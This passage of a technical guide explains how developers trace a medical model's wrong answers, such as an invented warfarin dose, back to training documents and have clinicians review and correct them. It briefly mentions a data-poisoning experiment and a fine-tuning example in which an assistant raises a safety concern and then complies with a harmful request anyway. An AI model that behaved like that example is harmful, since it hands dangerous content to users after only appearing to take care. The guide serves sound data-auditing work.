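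Another approach is to compute influence scores first and then check which of the top documents entail the wrong answer. Chang and colleagues did this for the 1,592 wrong answers about general facts. The stored gradients for the 365 million passages took up 87 TB. They then ran an entailment model on each top passage, three sentences at a time, and kept the highest score. In a manual check of 200 passages, the entailment model had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. In about half of its mistakes, the passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it.

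Only 7.1% of the top-ranked passages entailed the wrong answer, so someone reading all of them would have gone through about 14 passages for each one that supported it. Discarding the passages that fail the entailment check could save a lot of time, but it would have left nothing to read for more than 70% of the wrong answers. In the warfarin example, it would discard document C and with it the clue that the model had confused two drugs. Sorting the influential documents into two lists by whether they entail the answer is safer than deleting those that don't.

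Entailment models can handle this amount of text. *Med-V1* (2026), which presents small language models for checking biomedical claims, ran one of them on about 57,000 pairs of claims and cited sources from clinical guidelines. Accuracy is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues compared automatic judges with doctors and found that models built specifically for medical entailment agreed poorly with the doctors. The general-purpose models Llama 3.1 and Mistral agreed with them best.

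Developers can also merge the two rankings into one with the formula for combining BM25 with embeddings, giving each ranking a weight of 1. In the warfarin example, D ranks first on both lists and stays first. B, the correct drug label, ranks last by influence but second by BM25, because it uses nearly the same words as the answer. A and E, the two copies of the false post, tie for second and third by influence and for fourth and fifth by BM25. The combined scores are 0.03151 for B and 0.03150 for A and E, so the correct label ranks above both copies of the false post. A merged ranking is convenient, but it hides which kind of evidence gave a document its rank. Replacing BM25 with an entailment score would correct the order in this example, because B contradicts the answer.

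### A test with look-alike documents

To test whether a method can tell the source of an answer from a document that merely resembles it, researchers need to know the true source. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki for this purpose, a corpus of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles written by three language models about people, places and ideas that don't exist. The researchers generated five short questions for each article. They also produced paraphrases and new articles built around the same facts, which also count as correct sources.

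Other variants, called anti-documents, keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. The medical equivalent would be a page about warfarin that omits the dose or gives a different one, and such pages are common.

Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the FakeWiki text. They then asked the questions directly and in four altered forms. One form replaced many of the words with unrelated ones and supplied a key. The others placed the question in a role-play scene, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly. For each answer, a method had to rank the documents that supported it.

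SteerFuse, one of two proposed methods, needs no training of its own. It averages the model's hidden states as the model processes each document to get a direction in the model's internal space, then compares that direction with the output weights for the answer's tokens. This roughly estimates whether pushing the model's internal state toward the document would make the answer more likely. Finally, SteerFuse combines this estimate with a text-similarity score from SBERT, an embedding model.

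The other method is a small neural network trained on pairs of answers and known sources. It is also trained to give lower scores to wrong documents, including anti-documents. Li and colleagues trained it on answers linked to 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

The table gives the percentage of questions for which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The text-search column uses whichever of eleven methods did best for each model and type of question.

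| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The trained ranker beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. However, the comparison included no influence functions, and its eleven text methods didn't include BM25, which has done well in similar tests. The ranker also needs examples with known sources. A medical developer could create some by writing questions from drug labels and copying the labels with changed doses. But thousands of documents may mention a real drug's dose, while each fact in FakeWiki comes from one article and its variants.

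It is less clear how much the model's internal states contributed to SteerFuse. Merging improved on the better of its two parts by only 2.0 points on average, and about 96% of the improvement came from text similarity. Internal states helped most when words in the questions were replaced. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3-8B on direct questions, where SteerFuse found a correct source 76.4% of the time and the SBERT baselines that also used the question reached 39.7% at most. The text component inside SteerFuse may have been stronger than these baselines.

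Li and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused the answer. They didn't retrain the models without the top documents, so the results show how well the methods find supporting text in the models' training data.

### From a billion documents to a reading list

The following invented example combines a text filter, influence scores and an entailment check. The developers of the warfarin model have a billion pretraining documents and 10,000 fine-tuning examples. They search the pretraining corpus by drug name, dose and meaning, which returns 20,000 documents. They keep all the fine-tuning examples because there are few enough to score.

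| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All training data | 1,000,010,000 |
| Search the pretraining corpus and keep all fine-tuning examples | 30,000 |
| Score each document, merge copies and add their scores | 24,000 |
| Keep the items with the highest influence | 300 |
| Keep those that pass the entailment check, plus the 20 most influential others | 82 |

Suppose that 40 of the 300 influential items state the error. The entailment check passes 90% of the items that state it and 10% of those that don't, so it passes 36 items correctly and 26 by mistake, or 62 in all. The 20 extra items give a clinician a chance of seeing documents like C. At two minutes each, the clinician could read all 82 items in under three hours.

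An imperfect entailment check is much more useful when influence scores have already narrowed the list. Without them, the same check would have to cover all 24,000 items. If 240 of them state the error, the check would pass 216 correctly and 2,376 by mistake. The clinician would need about 86 hours to read the items that passed, and only one in twelve would contain the error.

The drawback is that the clinician never sees 200 items that state the error, because their influence scores are too low. Once the clinician has confirmed that 20 mg is wrong, though, developers can search the remaining text matches for other copies of the claim.

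### What a text filter can miss

The main objection to this procedure is that its first step discards influential documents that share no wording with the answer. Grosse and colleagues tried such a filter and warn that it would hide some of the most interesting cases, in which a model generalizes between passages that are related only abstractly.

Their results suggest that the problem grows with model size. They asked about a hypothetical deal between an AI system's helpfulness and its harmlessness, and the answer included the phrase "a race to the bottom". The most influential passage for a model with 810 million parameters contained the same phrase but was about something else, while the one for a model with 52 billion was about how to design the goals of AI systems.

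*LoRIF* reports that two influence methods ranked the same fine-tuning example first for many different sensitive questions, including one about verbal abuse and one about a consumer negligence claim. In the example, the assistant raises a safety concern, adds a disclaimer and then complies with a harmful request anyway. A search based on the model's internal representations returned texts that matched the questions' topics, but training on those texts for one more step affected the answers much less. A medical model could similarly learn, from examples that never mention the drug in question, to tell users to ask a doctor and then give a dose anyway.

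The objection is weaker for false facts, and a wrong dose is usually closer to a fact than to advice or style. Grosse and colleagues found that for simple factual questions, the 100 most influential passages often contained the information needed to answer them, in models of every size. Chang and colleagues found that the passages their method ranked highest were more likely to state the fact as models grew larger and were trained on more text. These results are compatible if larger models rely more on explicit statements for facts and more on abstract similarity for advice or style.

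There is also a mathematical link between text search and influence. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) works out the influence score for the simplest possible language model, which gives each word a fixed probability and ignores context. The result is approximately

score = Σ (word's share of the document × word's share of the answer) / word's probability

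Apart from scaling, this is a version of TF-IDF, a search formula related to BM25 that gives rare words more weight. If "warfarin" makes up a tenth of both texts and one in 100,000 words overall, it adds 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.00001 = 1,000 to the score. If "dose" makes up the same share of both texts but one in 1,000 words overall, it adds only 10. A text filter is therefore roughly an influence function for a very crude model. This makes it a reasonable first step, but the derivation doesn't apply to models that use context.

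The filter still misses the sources of some false facts. When Olmo 3 described antazoline as if it were naphazoline, the error probably came from texts about naphazoline, and a search for "antazoline" would miss any that didn't also mention antazoline. Developers can reduce this risk by also searching for drugs with similar names or uses, and by scoring all the fine-tuning data without a filter.

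Developers can also score a random sample of the pretraining corpus. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most of their questions, scanning about 5 million unfiltered passages would find ten as influential as the top ten from the text filter. At the speed reported in *LoRIF*, that would take about six and a half days. If developers store the gradients, they can reuse the sample for every later error. A sample is better for finding a pattern shared by many documents than for finding one faulty page.

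### Evidence from medical models

No one appears to have published a test of the combined procedure on a medical language model. Chang and colleagues' study of wrong answers comes closest in method, but it dealt with general facts, and they didn't retrain the model with any passages removed. Jørgensen and colleagues used medical data, but their influence test involved chest X-rays, so there was no text to check against the error.

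*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined how open pretraining corpora present clinical jargon and unsupported medical claims, and tested models on MedLingo, a new set of clinical abbreviations and terms. A term's frequency in patient records had little relation to its frequency in the public corpora. Peer-reviewed articles were the largest source of clinical jargon, but the sources varied widely between abbreviations. The study also found a very large share of low-quality and duplicated documents, which makes it more important to merge copies before ranking documents by influence.

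## How clinicians review the flagged documents

Developers can estimate whether a document pushed the model toward an answer and whether the document makes the same claim. Neither estimate shows whether the claim is true, so clinicians need to read the flagged documents before anyone edits the training data.

Clinicians should first check whether the model's answer is wrong, because an answer that developers marked wrong may be right. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. At least 27% of its reference answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the note. Grading against those answers made leading models look 16–23 percentage points less accurate than they were. A developer who traced every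 answer marked wrong on that test would have spent much of the time tracing correct answers.

### What a clinician can judge

Reviewers need medical knowledge to tell whether a claim in a training document is false, out of date, true only for certain patients, or true but about a different question from the user's.

The old conversion factor for methadone is a good example of an outdated claim. Doctors compare opioids by converting each dose to an equivalent amount of morphine. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to recommend multiplying by 12. It now recommends multiplying by 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. A dose of 70 mg a day therefore converts to 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Ye and colleagues note that some state guidance still uses the old rule, so a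 corpus could contain both conversion factors in official documents from the same year.

The exact wording of a claim can decide whether it is false or is true for only some patients. In the warfarin example, the forum post (Document A) describes 20 mg a day as "normal", which is false. If its author had written "my doctor has me on 20 mg", a clinician couldn't call the post false, because a few people inherit a resistance to warfarin and need unusually high doses. The model could learn the same wrong dose from either version.

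Clinicians can also judge how much harm a claim could do. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) presents an automatic filter that withholds a model's doubtful answers. For example, it withheld an answer that recommended cimetidine, an ulcer drug, for lung cancer. On 100 biomedical errors chosen because they could cause serious harm, the filter blocked 96%. But Akter and colleagues caution that it controls how often errors get through, not how severe they are, so a trivial mistake counts as much as a deadly one. Influence scores have the same limitation. A document with a potentially fatal error in the dose of warfarin could score the same as one with the wrong year for the drug's approval.

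It makes sense for reviewers to record two judgments for each document: whether the claim is medically sound and what harm it could cause. Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025) recommend assessing both in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians who work on fine-tuning data. They observe that in most published evaluations, people assess a model's answers and not the data it learned from.

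### Verdicts on the warfarin documents

A clinician who reviewed the five documents might record the following:

| Document | Is the claim right? | Harm if a patient took the stated dose of warfarin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forum post | No, 20 mg is not a normal dose | Severe, possibly fatal bleeding | False |
| B: warfarin label | Yes | Low, with regular INR tests | Sound |
| C: rivaroxaban text | Yes, for adults with atrial fibrillation whose kidneys work well enough | Severe, but the text is about another drug | Sound, possibly misapplied by the model |
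| D: answer key | No, 20 mg is above the usual range | Severe, possibly fatal bleeding | False |
| E: copy of A | No | Same as A | False |

For D, the clinician should also write the correct dose as a range adjusted to the INR. Otherwise a developer might replace 20 mg with another single figure, such as 5 mg, and teach the model that one dose suits everyone.

The verdict on C has to stay tentative, because a clinician can't tell from reading the text whether the model confused the two drugs.

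E needs no separate medical judgment, but developers can leave it among the other documents to check whether a reader gives the same verdict on the same text twice.

### How a flag can sway a reviewer

Reviewers who know that software flagged a document may look for faults in it and find some that aren't there. They might then reject an accurate text such as C. Nobody appears to have tested this with training documents, but a recent study shows that a label from an AI system can strongly affect doctors' judgment.

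In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat imaginary patients who had an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. Labels attributed to an AI system described half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were wrong, since the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

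Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
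| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to the patients with the favorable label and thought it worked better for them. In the second, they also rated a useless drug fairly highly, even for the group that supposedly responded poorly.

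One likely reason is that the label affected the evidence they collected. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only flagged documents can't conclude much from finding faults in many of them without knowing how common such faults are in the rest of the corpus.

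Choosing reviewers who are skeptical of AI may not reduce the labels' influence. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues found no significant link between the physicians' stated attitudes to AI and how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

The physicians knew nothing beforehand about the disease or the drug, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label could have been reasonable given that uncertainty. A cardiologist who reads a forum post about warfarin already knows the usual dose, so a flag would probably have less effect. The risk seems greater for rare drugs and unfamiliar conditions, where developers also most need help.

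Reviewers can keep the flag from swaying their judgment by forming an opinion before they see it. Vinas and colleagues mention this order as an alternative to the usual one, in which the AI's recommendation comes first. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of the physicians who tried out a decision-support system preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it.

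### A review protocol

There doesn't seem to be an established protocol for reviewing training documents that tracing methods have flagged, but developers can assemble one from related studies.

Each question should first be matched with reviewers in the relevant field. Ye and colleagues had three physicians mark which medical scores fell within their fields, then assigned each case accordingly. For the warfarin error, a suitable reviewer could be a cardiologist, a hematologist or a pharmacist who runs an anticoagulation clinic.

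The reviewers then need training. Nazar and colleagues recommend giving them standard questionnaires, checklists and guidelines, then holding a trial round before the final scoring to see whether they all understand the instructions. Answers can be "yes", "unclear" or "no", or a score from 1 to 5. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to advice, suggests using selected test cases to show new users a system's strengths and weaknesses. For document review, the cases should include some false alarms, such as an accurate drug label with a high influence score.

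Developers should mix unflagged documents with the flagged ones, put them all in random order and hide the scores. The unflagged documents should come from the same text search, because reviewers would easily spot an off-topic page as a decoy. Mixing them in prevents reviewers from assuming that every document has a fault. It also lets developers estimate how many faulty documents the tracing methods missed.

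Highlighting can reveal which documents were flagged. If developers use token scores to highlight the most influential sentence, only the flagged documents will have a highlight. Developers can avoid this by highlighting every sentence that mentions the drug and a dose, whether or not the document was flagged.

The reviewer reads the user's question and writes down an answer before opening the document. The reviewer then judges the document's claim, taking into account its date, country and source. The model's answer can stay hidden until the end. Alber and colleagues took a similar precaution in their poisoning experiment, in which reviewers rated passages without knowing which model had written them.

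Two reviewers should read each document independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Ye and colleagues used only one physician per case and list this as a limitation, because doctors make mistakes and can differ on ambiguous cases. Some disagreements come from the question. For example, many MedCalc-Bench notes describe weeks of treatment without saying which day to calculate the score for. The third reviewer should therefore be able to record that both verdicts are defensible and explain what each assumes.

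Using two reviewers, with a third for disagreements, takes more time than a single reading. Suppose developers add 40 unflagged documents to the 82 on the reading list in the earlier example. At two minutes per document, the two reviewers would need about eight hours in total. If they disagreed on 18 documents, the third would need a little over half an hour more. That much time is reasonable for an error that could kill a patient, but developers couldn't spend it on every minor mistake.

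### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers will agree on some documents by chance, especially if both call most of them sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two reviewers judge 100 documents:

| | Reviewer 2: faulty | Reviewer 2: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: faulty | 20 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1: sound | 5 | 65 |

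The two reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 documents, calling 20 faulty and 65 sound, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Reviewer 1 calls 30% of the documents faulty and reviewer 2 calls 25% faulty. If they assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would both say "faulty" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the documents and "sound" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, which is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb.

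When faulty documents are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on almost everything. Suppose the reviewers agree that two documents are faulty and 90 are sound, but reviewer 1 alone calls another five faulty and reviewer 2 alone calls another three faulty. They now agree on 92 documents instead of 85, but chance agreement is 0.887 and kappa falls to 0.29. The low value reflects a real problem, because the reviewers agreed on only two of the ten documents that at least one of them considered faulty.

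Adding unflagged documents can lower kappa in the same way, since most of them will be sound. Developers should therefore publish the full table of verdicts as well as kappa. For harm ratings from 1 to 5, they can use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

A low kappa in the trial round is a reason to rewrite the instructions before the main review begins. A high kappa shows that the reviewers apply the instructions in the same way, but not that their judgments are correct, because two doctors who learned the old methadone rule could agree perfectly and both be out of date.

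### Radiologists check the least valuable X-rays

An older imaging study shows why unflagged examples are useful. *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the data Shapley method could find wrong labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public set of chest X-rays. Its makers had extracted the labels from radiology reports with text-mining software.

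Data Shapley measures how much each training example adds to a model's performance. An example's Shapley value is the change in accuracy from adding it to the training set, averaged over all possible orders of adding the examples one at a time.

This divides the blame between duplicates, whereas removing one example at a time can hide their effect. Suppose that the warfarin model makes its mistake if it was trained on either document A or its copy E. A comes before E in half of the orders and gets all the blame in those, so each copy receives half. But the calculation requires training a model repeatedly, which is impractical for a large language model. Tang and colleagues made the calculation practical by using an existing neural network to summarize the images and retraining only a simple classifier on the summaries.

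In one study, each of 2,000 X-rays was given a value based on how well the classifier detected pneumonia. Three radiologists then relabeled the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest and 100 chosen at random. Their majority vote counted as the correct label.

| | Least valuable | Most valuable | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally labeled pneumonia | 13 | 100 | 5 |
| Mislabeled | 65 | 22 | 20 |
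| Wrongly labeled pneumonia | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly labeled no pneumonia | 52 | 0 | 16 |

At these rates, radiologists would have to check about 154 of the least valuable images to find 100 errors, compared with 500 random ones. The random group was needed to tell how many of the 65 errors were found because of the ranking and how many simply reflected poor labels throughout the dataset. The ranking also found errors that occurred naturally, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues had planted theirs in the CheXpert X-rays.

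The most valuable images were about as likely to be mislabeled as randomly chosen ones. All 22 mislabeled images showed some abnormality, such as a mass or a cloudy area in the lung, but not pneumonia. The training set contained few true cases of pneumonia, so these images probably still helped the classifier distinguish sick lungs from healthy ones. Because a wrong label can improve a model's overall score, reviewers shouldn't assume that a document is accurate just because it helps the model.

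When Tang and colleagues removed the images with the lowest values and retrained the classifier, its accuracy improved. But the values measure each image's effect on performance across 500 test images, so they can't explain why the classifier misclassified a particular patient.

### Physicians check a medical benchmark

The MedCalc-Bench audit shows how developers can combine automatic checks with a small amount of physicians' time. The benchmark contains 11,100 patient notes, each with a question about one of 55 medical scores. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note, then calculated the score with a program.

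Ye and colleagues first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check the 1,047 test answers. The model could search the web and see how the benchmark's makers had arrived at each answer. It checked every answer five times, and the team flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) that were marked wrong at least four times. A physician reviewed seven flagged answers in his own field and agreed with the model each time, though he could see its criticism while judging.

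The flagged answers contained several kinds of error. In one, GPT-4 seemed to have confused hemoglobin with albumin and recorded an impossible value. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice. A third applied a sodium correction that is valid for patients with high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

The team then had Gemini recalculate the scores from the notes alone, without the original answers. It again ran five times, and the team generally accepted a result if four runs agreed. This gave new answers for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases the model concluded that no answer was possible.

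Three physicians reviewed 50 of these 286 disputed cases. In most, they calculated the score themselves without seeing either answer. Their scores matched the new answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10. The team had selected cases with large disagreements, so the 20% match rate for the original answers doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The physicians apparently reviewed no cases where the two sets of answers agreed, so the audit can't show how many errors both sets share. A random sample of those cases would have provided an estimate.

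The team also recalculated about half of the benchmark's training answers and trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
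| 887 cases with recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' cases before training. The 13.5-point difference is good evidence that wrong answers in the training data made the model worse. The second row is less convincing, because the answers used for grading came from the same process as the new training answers. On three other medical tests, the advantage was only about 1 point.

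The audit examined the data directly rather than tracing a model's outputs to training examples. Its training experiment replaced many answers at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused any particular mistake. The experiment also shows that a correction can help without physicians reading every training example, since they checked none of the new training answers, only the test cases that the team used to judge the process.

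### Can models replace the clinicians?

Language models are clearly cheaper than clinicians for this review. In the earlier example, 24,000 items remained after the text search. Two clinicians who each read every item, at two minutes per item, would need a total of 1,600 hours. Developers can run a model over the same items in parallel and check each one several times.

Models are less accurate on difficult cases. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, the model's recalculated answers differed from the physicians' in 13 of the 50 disputed cases, even though the model had usually given the same result in at least four of five runs. Ye and colleagues point out that the runs shared one model and similar instructions, so if the model consistently misread a scoring rule, all five runs would contain the same mistake. GPT-4 differed from doctors on about one in eight judgments about whether a source supported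 a statement. Both models are old, and newer ones are probably more accurate, but a developer should measure their accuracy on the documents in question.

Models can accept a false claim because of where it appears. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study described earlier, models accepted false information from about 32% of the sources, according to The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*. The rate was almost 47% for realistic hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts. Models were also more likely to accept a claim if the prompt said a senior clinician had endorsed it. OpenAI's models were the most resistant, while others accepted up to 63.6% of false claims.

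In the warfarin example, a model would probably reject the forum post but might accept the same dose in a hospital note. The answer key in document D could also look reliable because it is short and resembles an exam answer. Clinicians should read such notes and answer keys themselves, even if a model has approved them. To check whether a model judge is responding to style, developers can give it the same claim as a forum post and as a hospital note and see whether its verdict changes.

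The best division of work is probably the one in the MedCalc-Bench audit, where models screened everything and physicians concentrated on the disputes. Developers should also send clinicians any case on which the model runs disagree. In the audit, the runs disagreed on 160 of the 1,047 test questions, which the team set aside. Clinicians should make the final decision on any document whose claim could seriously harm a patient and check a random sample of the documents the models approved.

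### Finding patterns across a dataset

Some faults are hard to see when reviewers read one document at a time. For example, each skin photograph in a training set may have the right diagnosis, but most of the photographs of cancer may come from one clinic. A model could then learn to recognize the clinic's camera instead of the disease.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that looks for such shortcuts before training. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images, to text and tables. G-AUDIT gives two scores to each attribute of the data it examines, such as the patient's age or the hospital.

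The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known

Suppose two clinics each supply 50 photographs, of which 40 show cancer at one clinic and 10 at the other. Half of all the photographs show cancer, so the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the clinic changes the odds to 80 to 20 one way or the other and reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits. The utility is the difference, 0.28 bits, which G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance.

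The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate model can work out the attribute from the data itself. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't exploit something it can't detect. The table gives some results for a public collection of 25,331 skin images:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
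| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked highest, probably because they reflect the camera or the clinic. The original image size remained detectable even after the team resized all the images to the same dimensions. The utility scores are small, but Drenkow and colleagues estimated that a shortcut of this strength could greatly reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial mark that was equally informative about the diagnosis, trained a model, and then reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images. Performance fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

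The researchers also applied G-AUDIT to 5,201 passages from medical records, in which models had to recognize stigmatizing language about patients. For two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, because all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

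G-AUDIT can't determine whether a pattern is a fault. A medically relevant attribute can score high on both measures and still be something the model should use. In the team's data on intensive care patients, for instance, it was easy to detect the use of norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. A clinician has to decide whether the drug's use is a fair sign of how ill the patient was or mainly reflects one hospital's habits.

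After clinicians review the documents, developers could use the utility score with the clinicians' verdicts as the labels. If most of the faulty answer keys came from one supplier or one year, reviewers would know where to look next. This would work best for fine-tuning data, since developers often don't have such details for web pages in a pretraining corpus.

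## Correcting the data and testing the repaired model

Developers can delete a faulty document, correct it, label it as outdated, give it less weight in training, or leave it alone and add new text. The best choice depends mostly on what the clinicians found wrong with the document.

| Finding | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False, with little else to teach | Delete | Forum post A and its copy E |
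| False answer to a useful question | Correct | Answer key D |
| True once, now outdated | Reword the claim and give the current one | The old conversion factor for methadone |
| Partly sound, or reviewers disagree | Reduce weight | A long forum thread with good and bad advice |
| Accurate, but the model confuses it with something else | Keep, and add text that draws the distinction | Rivaroxaban text C |

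Developers can correct document D with the dose range the clinician wrote down during the review. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, training on corrected answers made a model more accurate. For document C, developers could add a passage stating that doctors adjust warfarin doses based on a blood test but usually prescribe rivaroxaban at a fixed dose.

Developers reduce a document's weight by multiplying its loss by a number below 1. At a weight of 0.5, the document moves the parameters half as far in each training step.

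### Why a warning label may not work

Labeling outdated text may not stop a model from learning it as true, although a program could easily add "this guideline is no longer current" to thousands of pages. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models can learn a claim as true even when the training text repeatedly calls it false.

Researchers invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that presented each claim as fact, added several sentences before and after each document saying the claim was false, and fine-tuned a large Qwen model on them. The share of answers that treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% for documents without warnings. When the model read the same documents with warnings in its prompt, the share was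 only 15.3%.

Adding the true version of events lowered the share to 39.9%, and the more plausible claims were the hardest to correct. Rewording the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked much better, lowering the share to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. Developers should therefore rewrite the sentence that gives the old methadone factor, for example as "doctors should no longer multiply these doses by 12; the current factor is 4.7".

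These experiments were not medical, and the team trained a separate model on many documents about each claim. Labels may work better in pretraining, where the text is more varied. In rough early tests with retracted papers, though, Mayne and colleagues found that some models repeated a paper's findings even though they could identify the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The training data may also have included copies without the retraction notice.

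### How many documents to fix

Suppose the five warfarin documents are the whole training set, so removing a document lowers the margin by a fifth of that document's influence score. The margin starts at +1.0, so 20 mg is initially about 2.7 times as probable as the right dose.

| Step | Drop in margin | New margin | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | +1.0 | Wrong |
| Remove A | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 | +0.6 | Wrong |
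| Remove E as well | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 | +0.2 | Wrong |
| Remove D as well | 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6 | −0.4 | Right |

The model gives the right answer only after developers have removed all three false documents. If they tested the model after removing one or two, they would get the same wrong answer and might conclude that they had traced the wrong documents.

In theory, removing A, C and D would also work, giving a margin of −0.3, but it would discard C, which is accurate, and leave the false post in the corpus as E.

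Correcting D lowers the margin more than deleting it does. If the corrected answer key had the same score as the drug label, −1.5, replacing D with it would lower the margin by 0.2 × (3.0 + 1.5) = 0.9. Removing A would then be enough to bring the margin down to −0.3, although developers should still remove E.

Adding the scores gives only an approximation, because they describe small changes to the original model and removing one document out of five is a large change. Duplicates such as A and E also hide each other's effect. Developers have to retrain the model to measure the actual effect of removing documents.

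### Repairing the fine-tuning data

If the error comes from fine-tuning, developers can correct the data and repeat only that stage, starting from the model as it was before fine-tuning. This can take little computing time. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that selecting data and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 7.3 hours on one desktop graphics card. A Qwen model of the same size took 8.4 hours.

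The data came from HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 patient questions and doctors' replies from a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and only 27.7% received a relatively safe score of 1 or 2. One patient had pain and a swollen neck after root canal treatment and asked whether to cancel a flight and a diving trip. The doctor replied that there was no need to postpone the trip and gave doses for an antibiotic and two painkillers.

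The team had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 replies to make them safer. Five clinicians checked 25,000 of the rewritten replies in three rounds, and those replies became the trusted set. The candidate pool contained the other 20,000 rewritten replies and 5,000 original replies with harm scores of 4 or 5. The selection method, S-BDS, had to keep 20,000 of the 25,000 candidates without access to their harm scores, so a perfect selection would have dropped the 5,000 original replies.

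S-BDS gives each candidate a weight and looks for the weights and model parameters that minimize

(1 − γ) × loss on trusted examples + γ × weighted loss on candidates + λ × concentration penalty

The number γ sets the balance between trusted and candidate data. At each step, the program trains the model on a trusted example and a candidate, then adjusts the candidate's weight according to its loss. A reply that conflicts with the trusted examples tends to have a high loss, so its weight falls. The penalty, of strength λ, keeps a few candidates from taking most of the weight, which would make the rest hard to rank. The method is called "bilevel" because one level trains a model with the weights, and the other chooses the weights by how well that model does on the trusted set.

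The team then fine-tuned the original models on the selected replies. The medical score comes from HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4 judged the answers to 466 patient questions, and the safety score is the share it rated safe. SEAL is an earlier bilevel method without the penalty, and LESS compares gradients with those of the trusted set.

| Training data | Safe answers, Llama | Safe answers, Qwen | Medical score, Llama | Medical score, Qwen |
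|---|---|---|---|---|
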